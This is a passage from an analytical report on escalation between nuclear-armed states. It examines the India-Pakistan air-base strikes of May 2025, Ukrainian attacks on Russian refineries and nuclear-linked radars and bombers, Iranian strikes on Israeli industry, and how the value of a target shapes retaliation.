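On the night of 9 May, India attacked at least eleven military sites. The first wave hit the air bases at Nur Khan, Rafiqui, Rahim Yar Khan and Sukkur, according to the Indian air force, and the second hit Sargodha, Bholari and Jacobabad. India also attacked a drone or command site at Murid and radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said the leadership had wanted to send a message by striking "where it would hurt".

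Bases seem to have been partly interchangeable for this purpose. General Anil Chauhan, then India's Chief of Defence Staff, later said that the head of the air force had asked for permission to strike Sargodha. Chauhan agreed and told him to pick two more targets. One was Skardu, in the northern mountains. NDTV's *Weather Saved Pak's Skardu Base During Op Sindoor* reports that bad weather there led the air force to attack Bholari instead, more than a thousand kilometres away in the far south.

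Commercial satellite pictures confirm damage at most of the air bases India named. They show craters in the runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan, and large holes in hangars at Sukkur, Bholari and Jacobabad. It is unclear whether the hangars had aircraft inside. Repairs at Sargodha were visible by 11 May. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist at the Middlebury Institute, concluded that the bases had suffered some damage but could still operate.

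Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same night with larger drones than before and with conventionally armed Fatah-I and Fatah-II short-range ballistic missiles, which it had never used against India. It later claimed major damage at 15 air bases. India admitted limited damage at four stations (Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj), and no public image clearly shows more than that. Satellite images could miss damage from the drones' small warheads, but the missiles carried much larger ones, so Clary thinks most of the missiles probably missed or were intercepted.

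The two governments disagree about who attacked air bases first. Pakistan says it was responding to Indian missile strikes on three of its air bases. Indian officials say fast missiles were already arriving at their bases in Punjab after 1:40 a.m. Indian time, well over an hour before the explosions at Nur Khan. If the Indian times are right, both sides had decided to attack air bases before either knew what the other was doing that night.

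| Attack | What outside evidence or the victim's own admission supports | What only one government asserts |
|---|---|---|
| India on nine militant-linked sites, 7 May | Strikes in Kashmir and Punjab; missile debris | More than 100 militants dead (India); 31 to 40 civilians dead (Pakistan) |
| Pakistan on Indian aircraft, 7 May | Three crash sites, including a Rafale and a Mirage 2000 | Six aircraft shot down |
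| Pakistan on 15 places in India, 7–8 May | Heavy Indian air-defence fire; no visible damage | No attack took place (Pakistan) |
| India on air-defence sites, 8–9 May | Drone debris; four soldiers wounded and some equipment damaged | One radar knocked out at Lahore and another elsewhere |
| India on eleven military sites, 10 May | Damage at most of the air bases | Damage at Rafiqui and the three radar sites |
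| Pakistan on Indian air bases, 10 May | Limited damage at four stations | Major damage at 15 bases; destruction of part of an S-400 air-defence system |

The fighting stopped on the afternoon of 10 May, after American officials had spoken to both governments, and both declared victory. Crisis Group estimates that around 70 people died, while Clary says only that the toll was below 200. More than 50 people died in firing near the Line of Control, where the two armies had shelled each other's villages for decades. The strikes on the air bases killed far fewer people but had a much greater political effect.

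### Nur Khan and the nuclear command

Nur Khan was the most sensitive of the eleven sites. It is in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, and close enough to the capital, Islamabad, that the blasts woke people there. It also shares the large Chaklala military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons and plans for their use, though the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the air base.

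India knew what this closeness implied. When Bharti described the strike to reporters, he added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." The analyst Ankit Panda asked whether India had been knocking on the nuclear door. Clary answers in the Stimson Center paper that India was still several doors away, because hitting something near a nuclear headquarters is different from trying to hit the headquarters.

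That is a fair description of what India did, but Pakistani officers did not have the full target list at 2:30 a.m. They knew that cruise missiles were landing about a kilometre from the people who would carry out a nuclear order. Indian media reported that intercepted messages showed Pakistan worrying about attacks on its command systems. This is weak evidence because it comes from one side's intelligence service, but the worry would have been reasonable.

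A few hours after the strike, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on the use of nuclear weapons. By mid-morning the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. The announcement was the most open nuclear signal of the four days, and it came just as Pakistan was arranging a ceasefire. It may have been meant for Washington as much as for Delhi.

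The United States stepped in before the attack on Nur Khan, although some early press accounts said that alarm over the attack prompted it to. Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a likely "dramatic escalation" at about 9 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 May, more than five hours before the strike. American officials said they had received alarming intelligence but did not say what it was. They may have seen Pakistan preparing its missiles, or some change in its nuclear forces.

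Entanglement with nuclear weapons affected Pakistan's choice of weapons too. Its Babur cruise missile could have reached the Indian air bases, but every Babur belongs to the Strategic Plans Division and the missile can carry a nuclear warhead. *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (Faisal, Khan and Saadia, 2026) argues that Pakistan held the Babur back because observers would have taken its preparation as a sign of imminent nuclear use. Pakistan claimed to have hit a store of India's BrahMos missiles at Beas. India had been firing these supersonic cruise missiles, which Crisis Group describes as nuclear-capable. India has not acknowledged any damage at Beas.

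### A dam and a hillside

According to the accounts so far, the two countries deliberately attacked only militant sites and conventional military ones. Two reports would contradict this if they were true and the attacks were intentional.

The first concerns the Neelum-Jhelum hydropower project in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, near the Line of Control. Pakistan alleged that Indian fire had damaged the project's dam. At 969 megawatts, the plant is one of Pakistan's larger hydroelectric stations and would count as a strategic homeland asset on most readings. NDTV's *A Pretext To Target?* (2025) reports that India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, called the allegation an "absolute and complete fabrication" and asked whether Pakistan was looking for a pretext to attack similar infrastructure in India.

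Nobody outside the two governments is known to have established what happened. Artillery was firing along that part of the line, so a stray shell could have hit the dam without anyone in Delhi having targeted it. Pakistan described only partial damage, and the plant was producing no electricity at the time because a fault in its main tunnel had shut it down in 2024. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that Pakistan would tolerate losing a working power station.

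The argument over the dam still suggests that Misri saw attacking one as crossing a threshold. India had named the militant sites it bombed and would soon release satellite pictures of the air bases, but it rejected Pakistan's claim about the dam the day after Pakistan made it. In the same briefing, Misri raised the possibility of Pakistan attacking Indian dams in return, so he evidently thought that an attack on a dam would justify a similar reply.

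The second report concerns Kirana Hills, a ridge about 10 kilometres from Sargodha air base that analysts have linked to underground storage of nuclear weapons. Soon after the ceasefire, Indian social media filled with claims that India had bombed it and caused a radiation leak. The evidence was poor and included at least one video from another war. Bharti told reporters that India had not hit Kirana Hills, "whatever is there".

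In August 2026, Chauhan, by then retired, qualified this denial. He said India had not targeted the hills but had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha before the strikes. These weapons can stay in the air for about two hours, and one that finds nothing in that time comes down somewhere. Chauhan thought that one "must have come and hit one of those hills". Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected this and said that no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026).

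NDTV reported Chauhan's remarks as confirmation of a hit, but he was only offering a possible explanation for pictures of smoke in the Pakistani media. He did not mention any tracking data or imagery showing where the weapon fell. Both governments also have an interest in their versions, since Pakistan would not want to admit that anything had reached a nuclear site, nor India that it had aimed at one.

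If Chauhan is right, an Indian weapon landed on ground that may hold Pakistani nuclear warheads, in the middle of a missile war, and nothing followed. That offers only limited reassurance, because a Harop carries a small warhead designed to wreck a radar and would do little to a tunnel inside a mountain. Pakistan may not have noticed, or may have realised at once that it was a stray. A cruise missile that strayed there would have been much harder to dismiss. The accident did not require a major malfunction, since India was hunting radars within a few kilometres of the hills.

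Rabia Akhtar writes in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* that the 1988 agreement on nuclear installations held through the crisis. Neither country is known to have deliberately attacked a site on the other's list, though the lists are secret. The agreement also does not protect air bases or command offices, so India could strike Nur Khan and Sargodha without breaking it.

### The port of Karachi

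Karachi is Pakistan's largest city and handles much of its seaborne trade. India had attacked the port in December 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons. One day after full-scale war broke out, Indian missile boats sank Pakistani warships off Karachi and set fire to its oil tanks.

In May 2025, the Indian navy sent ships into the northern Arabian Sea. Vice Admiral A. N. Pramod told reporters on 11 May that the ships had been ready to strike chosen targets at sea and on land, including Karachi. The ships did not fire, but Indian drones reached the city. Pakistan said the drones killed civilians, though their targets seem to have been air defences.

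Pakistan apparently took the danger seriously. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to the Modi government, reported that on the morning of 10 May a Pakistani officer used the military hotline to ask about an imminent attack on the port. The call does not appear in the Indian government's timeline, and Clary suggests Gupta may have got some details wrong. Pakistan was pressing for a ceasefire by then in any case.

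This was the closest thing in the four days to a decision about a major economic target. India had ships in place and a precedent from 1971, but it left the port alone. The significance of that is easy to overstate. In 1971 India wanted to cut Pakistan's supplies to win a war, whereas in 2025 it wanted to punish Pakistan for a terrorist attack, and burning oil tanks would have done little for that purpose. The order to attack might also have come on a fifth day of fighting. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports Chauhan as saying that India approved further strikes on Sargodha even after Pakistan had asked for talks, to keep control of the last blow. That suggests the government was willing to keep fighting but was choosing air bases as targets.

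### How far the zone has moved

India's targets have changed considerably since it and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. In 1999 India bombed only its own side of the Line of Control. In 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, India said its commandos had crossed the line on foot to attack militant staging posts nearby, but Pakistan denied this. In 2019 India sent aircraft to bomb a camp beyond the disputed territory. On 7 May 2025 it hit militant targets in Muridke and Bahawalpur, and by 10 May it was attacking the Pakistani air force.

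Pakistan's responses also escalated. Its air force mostly stayed out of the fighting in 1999 and bombed near some army positions in 2019. In 2025 Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at Indian air bases, and Indian defences reportedly intercepted one of the missiles near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres inside India.

The demonstrated zone has grown in two ways. Attacks have reached further from the border, and they have moved from peripheral targets to conventional bases. The second change matters more, because Pakistan relies on its air bases for defence, as it does not on a seminary in Bahawalpur. India went from striking militant headquarters to striking runways in three days, after taking 26 years to extend its attacks from its own mountains to the Punjabi heartland.

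Until May 2025, no nuclear-armed state had ever deliberately bombed another's main air bases. None has attacked another's refineries or power stations, but that could change too. These precedents describe what governments have chosen so far, and India and Pakistan have both since announced that they will choose differently. Modi said on 12 May that India had only paused its operation and that the operation had set a "new normal". He and other officials have suggested that they will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war by Pakistan. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said Pakistan's new normal was "quid pro quo plus", meaning a reply somewhat larger than the attack. If both sides mean this, the next conflict will start at the level of force at which the last one ended.

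However, the targets so far have shifted from one kind of military or quasi-military site to another. Both sides expect air bases to be attacked in a war. Runway craters can be filled within days, as the repairs at Sargodha showed, and neither country lost anything that its economy depended on. India and Pakistan have had several chances to attack each other's industry and have not clearly done so. There have been few rounds of fighting, and the longest missile exchange lasted only four days, so it is hard to say whether they regard industry as a separate category of target or have not yet escalated that far.

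### Threats about the next round

Statements since the ceasefire suggest that at least some Pakistani leaders do not regard industry as off limits. The best-documented threat comes from the army's chief spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry. When *The Economist* asked him in August 2025 how Pakistan would respond to another Indian attack, he said on the record that "we'll start from the east of India" and that Indians could be struck everywhere.

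Chaudhry did not specify any targets in the east. Unnamed Pakistani officials then explained that he meant India's eastern economic hubs, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns India of deep strikes* (2025). The places listed by the newspaper's sources included Kolkata, Patna and the steel cities of Jamshedpur, Bokaro and Rourkela. The newspaper described these areas as home to industrial zones, power generation, ports, and large IT and data hubs. This is much vaguer than a threat to bomb a particular data centre, but it does include data infrastructure among the possible targets of an attack on India's economy.

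A few days later, Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, spoke at a private dinner for about 120 Pakistani-Americans in Tampa, Florida. The organisers banned phones, and there is no public transcript. ThePrint's *Asim Munir’s India nuke threat from US ballroom* reconstructed the speech from several guests' memories. In this account, Munir said that Pakistan would begin in India's east, "where they have located their most valuable resources", and then move west. He also said that Pakistan would wait for India to finish any dam on the Indus rivers and then destroy it with ten missiles, and that if Pakistan thought it was going down, it would take half the world with it.

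He also mentioned a social media post from the fighting, which he said he had arranged. It paired a picture of Mukesh Ambani, India's richest industrialist, with a Quranic verse in which birds destroy an army by dropping stones on it. He reportedly said the post was meant to show India what Pakistan would do next time.

Ambani's company, Reliance, owns the world's largest single-site oil refinery, at Jamnagar in Gujarat. S&P Global (2026) gives its capacity as 1.4 million barrels of crude a day. Many Indian outlets reported that Munir had threatened the refinery by name. Business Today's *Pakistan army chief Asim Munir singles out Mukesh Ambani's Jamnagar refinery* (2025) does so, taking its quotation about the post from the *Times of India*. ThePrint's reconstruction includes the post and the picture of Ambani but not the word Jamnagar. A guest or reporter may have added the name, since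 the refinery is the obvious target to think of when someone threatens Ambani from the air.

Pakistan has disputed the reports without giving its own full version. Its foreign ministry accused India of twisting Munir's words, according to Dawn's *Foreign Office slams India’s MEA for ‘twisting’ COAS Asim Munir’s remarks* (2025). The Star's *India decries 'sabre rattling' after Pakistan army chief's reported nuclear remarks* (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify the remarks, and that an excerpt Pakistani security officials shared did not include the nuclear one. The threat to the dam has slightly better support because *Dawn*, a leading Pakistani newspaper, also reported it, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nuclear Sabre-rattling Is Pakistan's Stock-in-trade*. The specific threat to Jamnagar has the weakest support.

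Threats are easy to make, and Pakistan has good reason to keep India worried about its refineries whether or not it would ever fire at them. These statements add nothing to the demonstrated zone, but they do show what Pakistani officers think India would most hate to lose. The remark about the dam, if Munir made it, goes further. It effectively describes a preventive strike, since Pakistan would be destroying a costly civilian structure to keep India from later gaining power over Pakistan's water supply.

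Pakistan has also been building weapons for longer-range conventional attacks. Mandal's *Pakistan establishes rocket force, unveils new missile* reports that on 13 August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced a new Army Rocket Force Command, which would operate missiles with conventional warheads. A new cruise missile, the Fatah-IV, had appeared the day before. Faisal and colleagues give its range as up to 700 kilometres. They explain that the new command answers to army headquarters, has its own staff and stock of missiles, and is separate from the nuclear chain of command. The command is meant to solve the problem Pakistan had with the Babur in May. In the next crisis, Pakistan could fire deep into India without using any part of its nuclear force.

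Pakistan could carry out only some of its threats with the new missiles. Jamnagar is within a few hundred kilometres of Pakistan, so the Fatah-IV could reach it easily. Kolkata, Patna and Jamshedpur are more than a thousand kilometres away, beyond the missile's range. To start from the east, as Chaudhry promised, Pakistan would need either a way to launch from closer or the longer-range ballistic missiles it built to carry nuclear warheads. If it fired those ballistic missiles, India would have only minutes to guess whether the warheads were nuclear.

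Faisal and colleagues see a more general problem with the reform. They expect separate conventional missiles to make a limited war easier to control, and therefore easier to start. They also describe the new force's targets as military, such as air bases and ammunition depots, but the same missiles would work just as well against a refinery. The Iranian strikes on energy sites in the Gulf in 2026 showed Pakistani planners how quickly a missile war can spread to such sites.

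## Attacks on the vital assets of Russia and Israel by states without nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed rivals have so far not attacked each other's refineries, but Ukraine and Iran, which have no nuclear weapons, have attacked refineries in Russia and Israel. Ukrainian drones have also damaged a radar that warns Moscow of nuclear attack and burned bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Iranian missiles have hit Israel's largest oil refinery in two separate wars. Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country, and analysts estimate that Israel, which has never confirmed having any, has about 90. Neither has responded with a nuclear weapon, which is evidence against the view that hitting a nuclear power's vital assets must end in catastrophe.

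### Russia's refineries

Ukraine began regular drone attacks on Russian refineries in early 2024. The US government disliked them at first, and that April Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, told senators that the attacks could affect world energy prices and that Ukraine would do better to hit military targets. Ukraine continued the attacks and chose its targets more carefully. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* notes that the earlier raids were smaller and mostly hit oil storage, while those since August 2025 have concentrated on refineries and pumping systems.

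A refinery depends on a few large units that separate and process crude oil, and these can take months to repair, while a storage tank is fairly simple to replace. According to Meduza's *FT: US and France gave Ukraine intelligence* (2026), Ukrainian planners now try to keep each refinery offline for as long as possible. Engineers tell the drone operators which components matter most, and the drones hit the same equipment again before the Russians have finished repairing it.

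The latest round began in late October 2026, after an energy ceasefire announced by Donald Trump collapsed. By 10 November, Ukraine had hit plants with about 30% of Russia's refining capacity, according to industry sources cited in Meduza's *Reuters: Ukraine has knocked out 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) reports that by 18 November the attacks had disrupted or halted 15 of the 35 largest refineries, up from nine a week earlier, and that refineries were processing 45% less crude than in late October. The strikes ranged from the region next to Ukraine to the Urals, about 1,500 kilometres away, according to *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November* (Zoria, 2026).

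Russia made about 2.5 million tonnes of gasoline in November, down from 3.4 million in October and 3.5 million in November 2025. International Business Times' *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Keep Hitting Russian Refineries* (2026), which takes these figures from Reuters, reports that daily output fell 24% in a month. Production dropped below domestic demand, so Russia imported more fuel, and several regions limited how much people could buy. Strikes on ports have also restricted exports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*.

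Some estimates are higher. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) counts 17 refineries attacked and about 60% of refining capacity "affected". But a refinery can count as affected when it has lost one unit for a few days, so the output figures are a better guide to what Russia lost. The 24% fall in gasoline output is smaller than the 45% fall in crude processing partly because the first is an average for the whole month, while the second is for the middle of November, when many plants were down at once.

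Any one of Russia's 35 large refineries is a doubtful example of a strategic homeland asset, since losing it would barely affect the country, but the refining industry as a whole clearly qualifies. Ukraine has put a large part of that industry out of action, at least temporarily, and the Russian state has continued to function.

### Early-warning radars and bombers

Ukraine has also attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In late May 2024, a drone damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, another drone flew to a similar radar near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan, apparently doing little damage. These radars detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away, and without them Russia would have less time to find out whether it was under nuclear attack. An American official told the Washington Post that the strikes worried Washington because the radars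 had played no part in the war against Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said Russia used them to monitor Ukrainian military activity.

A year later, Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers. Its security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries. On 1 June 2025, it launched them close to several air bases, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them, which fits the satellite pictures better. Most of the aircraft lost were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia no longer builds.

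Both types can carry nuclear weapons, but Ukraine wanted to destroy them because Russia had been using them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. This dual use was a clear case of entanglement. Moscow could have treated the raid as an attack on its nuclear deterrent but chose not to. It could safely make that choice because most of its warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, which the drones did not hit.

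### Russia's replies and its nuclear doctrine

Russia mostly responded with more of the drone and missile attacks it was already carrying out. On 4 June 2025, Trump said Vladimir Putin had told him "very strongly" that Russia would have to respond to the attack on the bombers. Two nights later, Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine and described the strikes as a response to Kyiv's "terrorist acts". By Ukraine's count, however, Russia had launched 472 drones the night before the bombers were attacked, so it is hard to tell how the response differed from Russia's earlier large attacks. Russia is not known to have responded separately to the radar strikes.

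Russia has responded to the loss of its refineries mainly by attacking Ukraine's electricity supply, though it began those attacks in October 2022, long before the refinery campaign. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Answer to Trump's Energy Ceasefire?* counts 76 Russian attacks on the Ukrainian energy system in a single week of October 2026. That month Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said he would stop hitting refineries only if Russia stopped hitting the grid. *'We have one refinery'* (Fornusek, 2026) explains that a truce covering only refineries would have given Ukraine almost nothing, because it has just one, which is badly damaged.

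Russia also changed its published rules for using nuclear weapons. Putin described the planned changes on 25 September 2024 (Liang and Mutalov, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, 2024). He signed the new doctrine on 19 November, two days after news broke that President Biden had let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles into Russia. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the new version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), puts "and (or)" between sovereignty and territorial integrity, so a critical threat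 to territorial integrity alone would be enough.

The table sets the most relevant clauses beside things that Ukraine and its supporters have done.

| Clause in the 2024 doctrine | What arguably falls under it |
|---|---|
| Action against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | The radar strikes of 2024 (the 2020 doctrine had a very similar clause) and the attack on the bombers in 2025 |
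| Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity | Ukraine's occupation of part of Russia's Kursk region from August 2024 to spring 2025 |
| Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border | Nights on which Ukraine sent hundreds of drones |
| Aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support counts as a joint attack | Ukrainian strikes with American, British or French help |

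These clauses permit nuclear use but do not require it. The doctrine lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use and leaves the decision to the president. If the clauses required a nuclear response, Russia would have used nuclear weapons several times by now. The conditions also do not mention refineries or industry. The closest item is in a separate list of military risks and covers attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities that could cause a disaster.

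Two days after Putin signed a revised nuclear doctrine, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry several nuclear warheads but carried none that day, and Moscow warned Washington about half an hour in advance. Putin threatened to attack Western countries that supported Ukrainian strikes inside Russia. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought his threats were still largely rhetorical, according to Kyiv Post.

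In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, explained why Russia had not used nuclear weapons. Open Magazine's *Dmitry Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear* (2026) quotes him as writing that Ukraine and its supporters had "formally" already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, but that the president is guided by the "proportionality between the actual damage inflicted and the retaliatory measures". Lenta.ru's *Медведев объяснил неприменение Россией ядерного оружия в ходе СВО* (2026) reports him as saying that events had not so far created a direct need to use nuclear weapons.

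As Sanders (2026) points out in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, Medvedev often makes nuclear threats and has limited direct power. His article was partly another threat, but in it a senior Russian still admits that the decision to use nuclear weapons depends on the amount of damage rather than on the published conditions. On his account, Russia might respond with nuclear weapons to an attack that did far more damage.

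### Haifa and Rehovot

Israel started its war with Iran on 13 June 2025 by bombing nuclear sites and killing military commanders and scientists. It soon also attacked Iranian gas and fuel facilities. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles over twelve days. Israel and its allies intercepted most of them, but some hit economically and scientifically important sites.

On 15 June, Iranian missiles struck the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, one of Israel's leading research centres. They hit two buildings directly and damaged dozens of laboratories. Nobody died, because it was night, but scientists lost samples and years of work, and the institute put the damage at several hundred million dollars. Iran probably chose the target deliberately, because Israel had just killed several Iranian nuclear scientists and the institute has links to Israeli defence research.

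Missiles also hit the Bazan refinery in Haifa. The Yeshiva World's *BAZAN DAMAGE*, which draws on an Israeli Interior Ministry document, reports that the attack killed three employees and knocked out the plant's own power station, forcing the whole refinery to shut down. The company estimated the damage at $150 million to $200 million. Iranian missiles damaged the refinery again in the 2026 war. Together, the two attacks hit gas turbines, steam boilers, electrical rooms and a fuel tank that the company must replace. The ministry does not expect repairs to finish before 2028.

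Israel has only two oil refineries, and Bazan is the larger. The loss of Bazan was therefore much more sudden and concentrated than anything Russia has suffered from a single Ukrainian raid. Israel could still bear it because it can import fuel, and its energy officials said the country had not needed to use its emergency reserves.

Israel was already bombing Iran when the refinery burned, and it responded by continuing. By June 2026, each side was openly retaliating for attacks on its industry by attacking the other's. On 8 June, Israel attacked 15 targets in Iran, including a large petrochemical plant, according to IsraelInfo's *Иран ответил несколькими залпами ракет*. Iran and its Yemeni allies fired missiles in return, and one missile damaged several buildings in the West Bank. According to APA's *IRGC strikes Haifa in retaliation for petchem attack* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards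 claimed to have hit industrial sites in Haifa in retaliation for the attack on the plant. The Guards warned that further attacks of this kind would make every energy site in the region a target.

### Why neither state used a nuclear weapon

All of these attacks came during existing wars. Russia had invaded Ukraine two years before the refinery campaign began, and Israel had bombed Iran for two days before Iran hit Haifa. Russian and Israeli leaders had already decided what they were fighting for and what weapons they would use, and an attack on a refinery gave them little reason to reconsider.

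In Russia's case the damage also built up slowly. A long-range drone carries a small warhead, and the first ones mostly burned storage tanks. Russia had spare refining capacity and could repair one plant while Ukraine was attacking the next. No single raid did enough damage to make using a nuclear weapon for the first time since 1945 look like a sensible response. This doesn't explain the Haifa case, where one attack shut Israel's main refinery. It seems more important there that Israel could manage without the refinery for a while.

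Russia and Israel could also hit back hard with conventional weapons. Russia could black out Ukrainian cities, and Israeli aircraft could bomb almost anywhere in Iran. A nuclear strike would have added little. It would not have stopped Ukraine's drones, which are launched from many scattered and mobile sites, and it would have worked less well against Iran's missile launchers than hunting them from the air did.

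Nuclear retaliation would have done Russia and Israel enormous political harm. China and India buy much of Russia's oil, and both have spoken against the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. American officials said in 2022 that they had privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences if it used them. In November 2026, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. Israel would have had to end decades of official silence about its arsenal and would have risked losing the American support that its air defences partly depend on.

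These reasons all favour the same outcome, so we cannot tell from the two wars which mattered most. That makes the lesson hard to apply elsewhere, because in an attack by one nuclear power on another, some of these conditions would still hold and others would not.

### What carries over to a nuclear dyad

Ukraine cannot answer a nuclear weapon with one of its own, so Russia could have used one with less fear of nuclear retaliation than it would have had against the United States. It still held back while losing bombers and much of its fuel production. This is a serious reason to think that the United States and China would be even less willing to use nuclear weapons against each other, since each could retaliate in kind. The two wars also show that a nuclear-armed state does not always use its weapons when someone wrecks an important part of its economy.

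But these cases show only that there was no nuclear use. The fighting in Ukraine has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and it was already a major war before Ukraine hit the first Russian refinery. Between two nuclear-armed states at peace, the main worry is that a strike would start a major war. Neither case can show whether it would, because in both the war came first.

The attackers were also much weaker than their victims. A Ukrainian drone could damage a radar at Armavir, but Moscow knew that no Ukrainian nuclear missiles would follow. If an American missile had hit the same radar, Russian commanders would have had to decide, possibly with only minutes to do so, whether the United States was blinding them before a nuclear first strike. The same damage would have caused far more fear about what came next, and that fear is a large part of what makes attacks on nuclear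 forces dangerous.

The same difference affects conventional retaliation. Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations for four years, and Ukraine has never been able to threaten Russia with destruction. Hitting back was therefore a fairly safe way for Russia's leaders to punish Ukraine and show their public that they were doing something. If China and the United States bombed each other's industry, each would be retaliating against a country that could respond with nuclear weapons. Conventional retaliation helped to keep these two wars non-nuclear, but between nuclear powers it would be the most likely way for the fighting to escalate.

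A sudden attack in peacetime would also give leaders no time to get used to the loss. Russia had almost three years between the first regular refinery strikes and the shortages of November 2026, in which it strengthened its air defences, learned to repair plants faster and saw that the state was not collapsing. A government that lost something comparable in one night would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether more attacks were coming.

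### Nuclear-armed helpers

The war in Ukraine involves a nuclear dyad in one respect, because the United States has been helping Ukraine hit Russian refineries. Euromaidan Press' *US intelligence helps Ukraine strike Russian oil refineries* (2025), citing the Financial Times, dates the help from at least July 2025, after a phone call between Trump and Zelensky. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Intelligence Helps Ukraine Strike Russian Energy Infrastructure* (2025), American intelligence helps set the drones' routes, altitude and timing to avoid Russian air defences. Three of the newspaper's sources said Washington was closely involved at every stage of planning. The purpose was to weaken Russia's economy and push Putin into peace talks.

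In July 2026, according to Meduza's account of a Financial Times report, Ukrainian officials said that French as well as American intelligence had helped Ukraine map Russian air defences and learn exactly "where to hit". Britain has supplied both advice and Storm Shadow cruise missiles. Ukraine's military said it fired the missiles in October 2025 at a chemical plant in Bryansk that makes explosives, and in December at the Novoshakhtinsk oil refinery.

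Most of the evidence for the intelligence help comes from unnamed officials. The Ukrainians among them have an interest in showing that Washington is on their side, but American officials confirmed the story in 2025, and the accounts have stayed consistent since. If the accounts are right, three nuclear-armed states have knowingly contributed to the destruction of another's strategic industry, which counts as a joint attack under Russia's doctrine.

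Russia has not openly attacked any of the three. Its drones and aircraft have strayed or flown into NATO airspace without striking such assets. European governments accuse Russia of arson and sabotage on their territory. If they are right, Russia has responded to partly concealed attacks with partly concealed attacks of its own. So a nuclear power can seriously harm another's economy through a third country without starting a direct war between the two, at least while that third country is already fighting.

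This is the closest recorded case to one nuclear power attacking another's strategic industry, but it still falls some way short of an open attack. Ukrainians launch the drones, and Kasapoglu notes that Kyiv has the final say over targets. Russia can therefore hold Ukraine responsible and punish it, which is easier and much safer than attacking the United States. Ukraine also has an obvious right to fight back against an invader, so even countries that dislike the refinery strikes do not regard them as the start of a new war.

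As of October 2025, Washington had not publicly acknowledged the help. That makes it easier for Putin to ignore it, as Washington publicly ignored the Soviet pilots over Korea. Even if everyone involved knows the truth, a leader who has not officially admitted that the United States attacked his country does not have to explain to the public why he did nothing.

Help of this kind can also grow in small steps and stop quickly. The United States went from criticising the refinery strikes in 2024 to helping plan them in 2025, and Russia had no obvious moment in between to declare that the help had gone too far. In March 2025, Trump suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on Zelensky. Russia can hope that he will do so again, but attacking Americans would probably end that hope.

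An American missile fired openly at a Russian refinery would have none of these features. Russia would know who fired it and could not pretend otherwise, and retaliating against Ukraine would not answer the attack. A government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre in peacetime would be in the same position as the United States, unless it found a country already at war with that rival and willing to fire the missile.

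## How the value of a target drives escalation

The value of a target can push a government towards a harsher reply in four ways: through the loss itself, fear of further losses, a shift in relative power, and what the victim concludes about the attacker's aims. Each explanation has a weak point, and an attack on a valuable site may not involve all four. The value of what an attack destroys does not determine the reply by itself. In 1969 China's leaders left Beijing for fear of an attack that never came, while in November 2026 Russia lost a large share of its fuel production and kept fighting much as before.

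### The loss itself

The simplest explanation is that a bigger loss hurts more. People who have lost their jobs or their electricity want someone punished, and a government that does nothing looks weak. Leaders may also become reckless about the risk of war. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that someone who has not come to terms with a loss will often take a gamble he would normally refuse, in the hope of recovering it.

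However, retaliating for a bombed refinery does not repair it, so a leader who thinks coolly will consider only what happens next. A large enough loss may also leave a country less able to fight.

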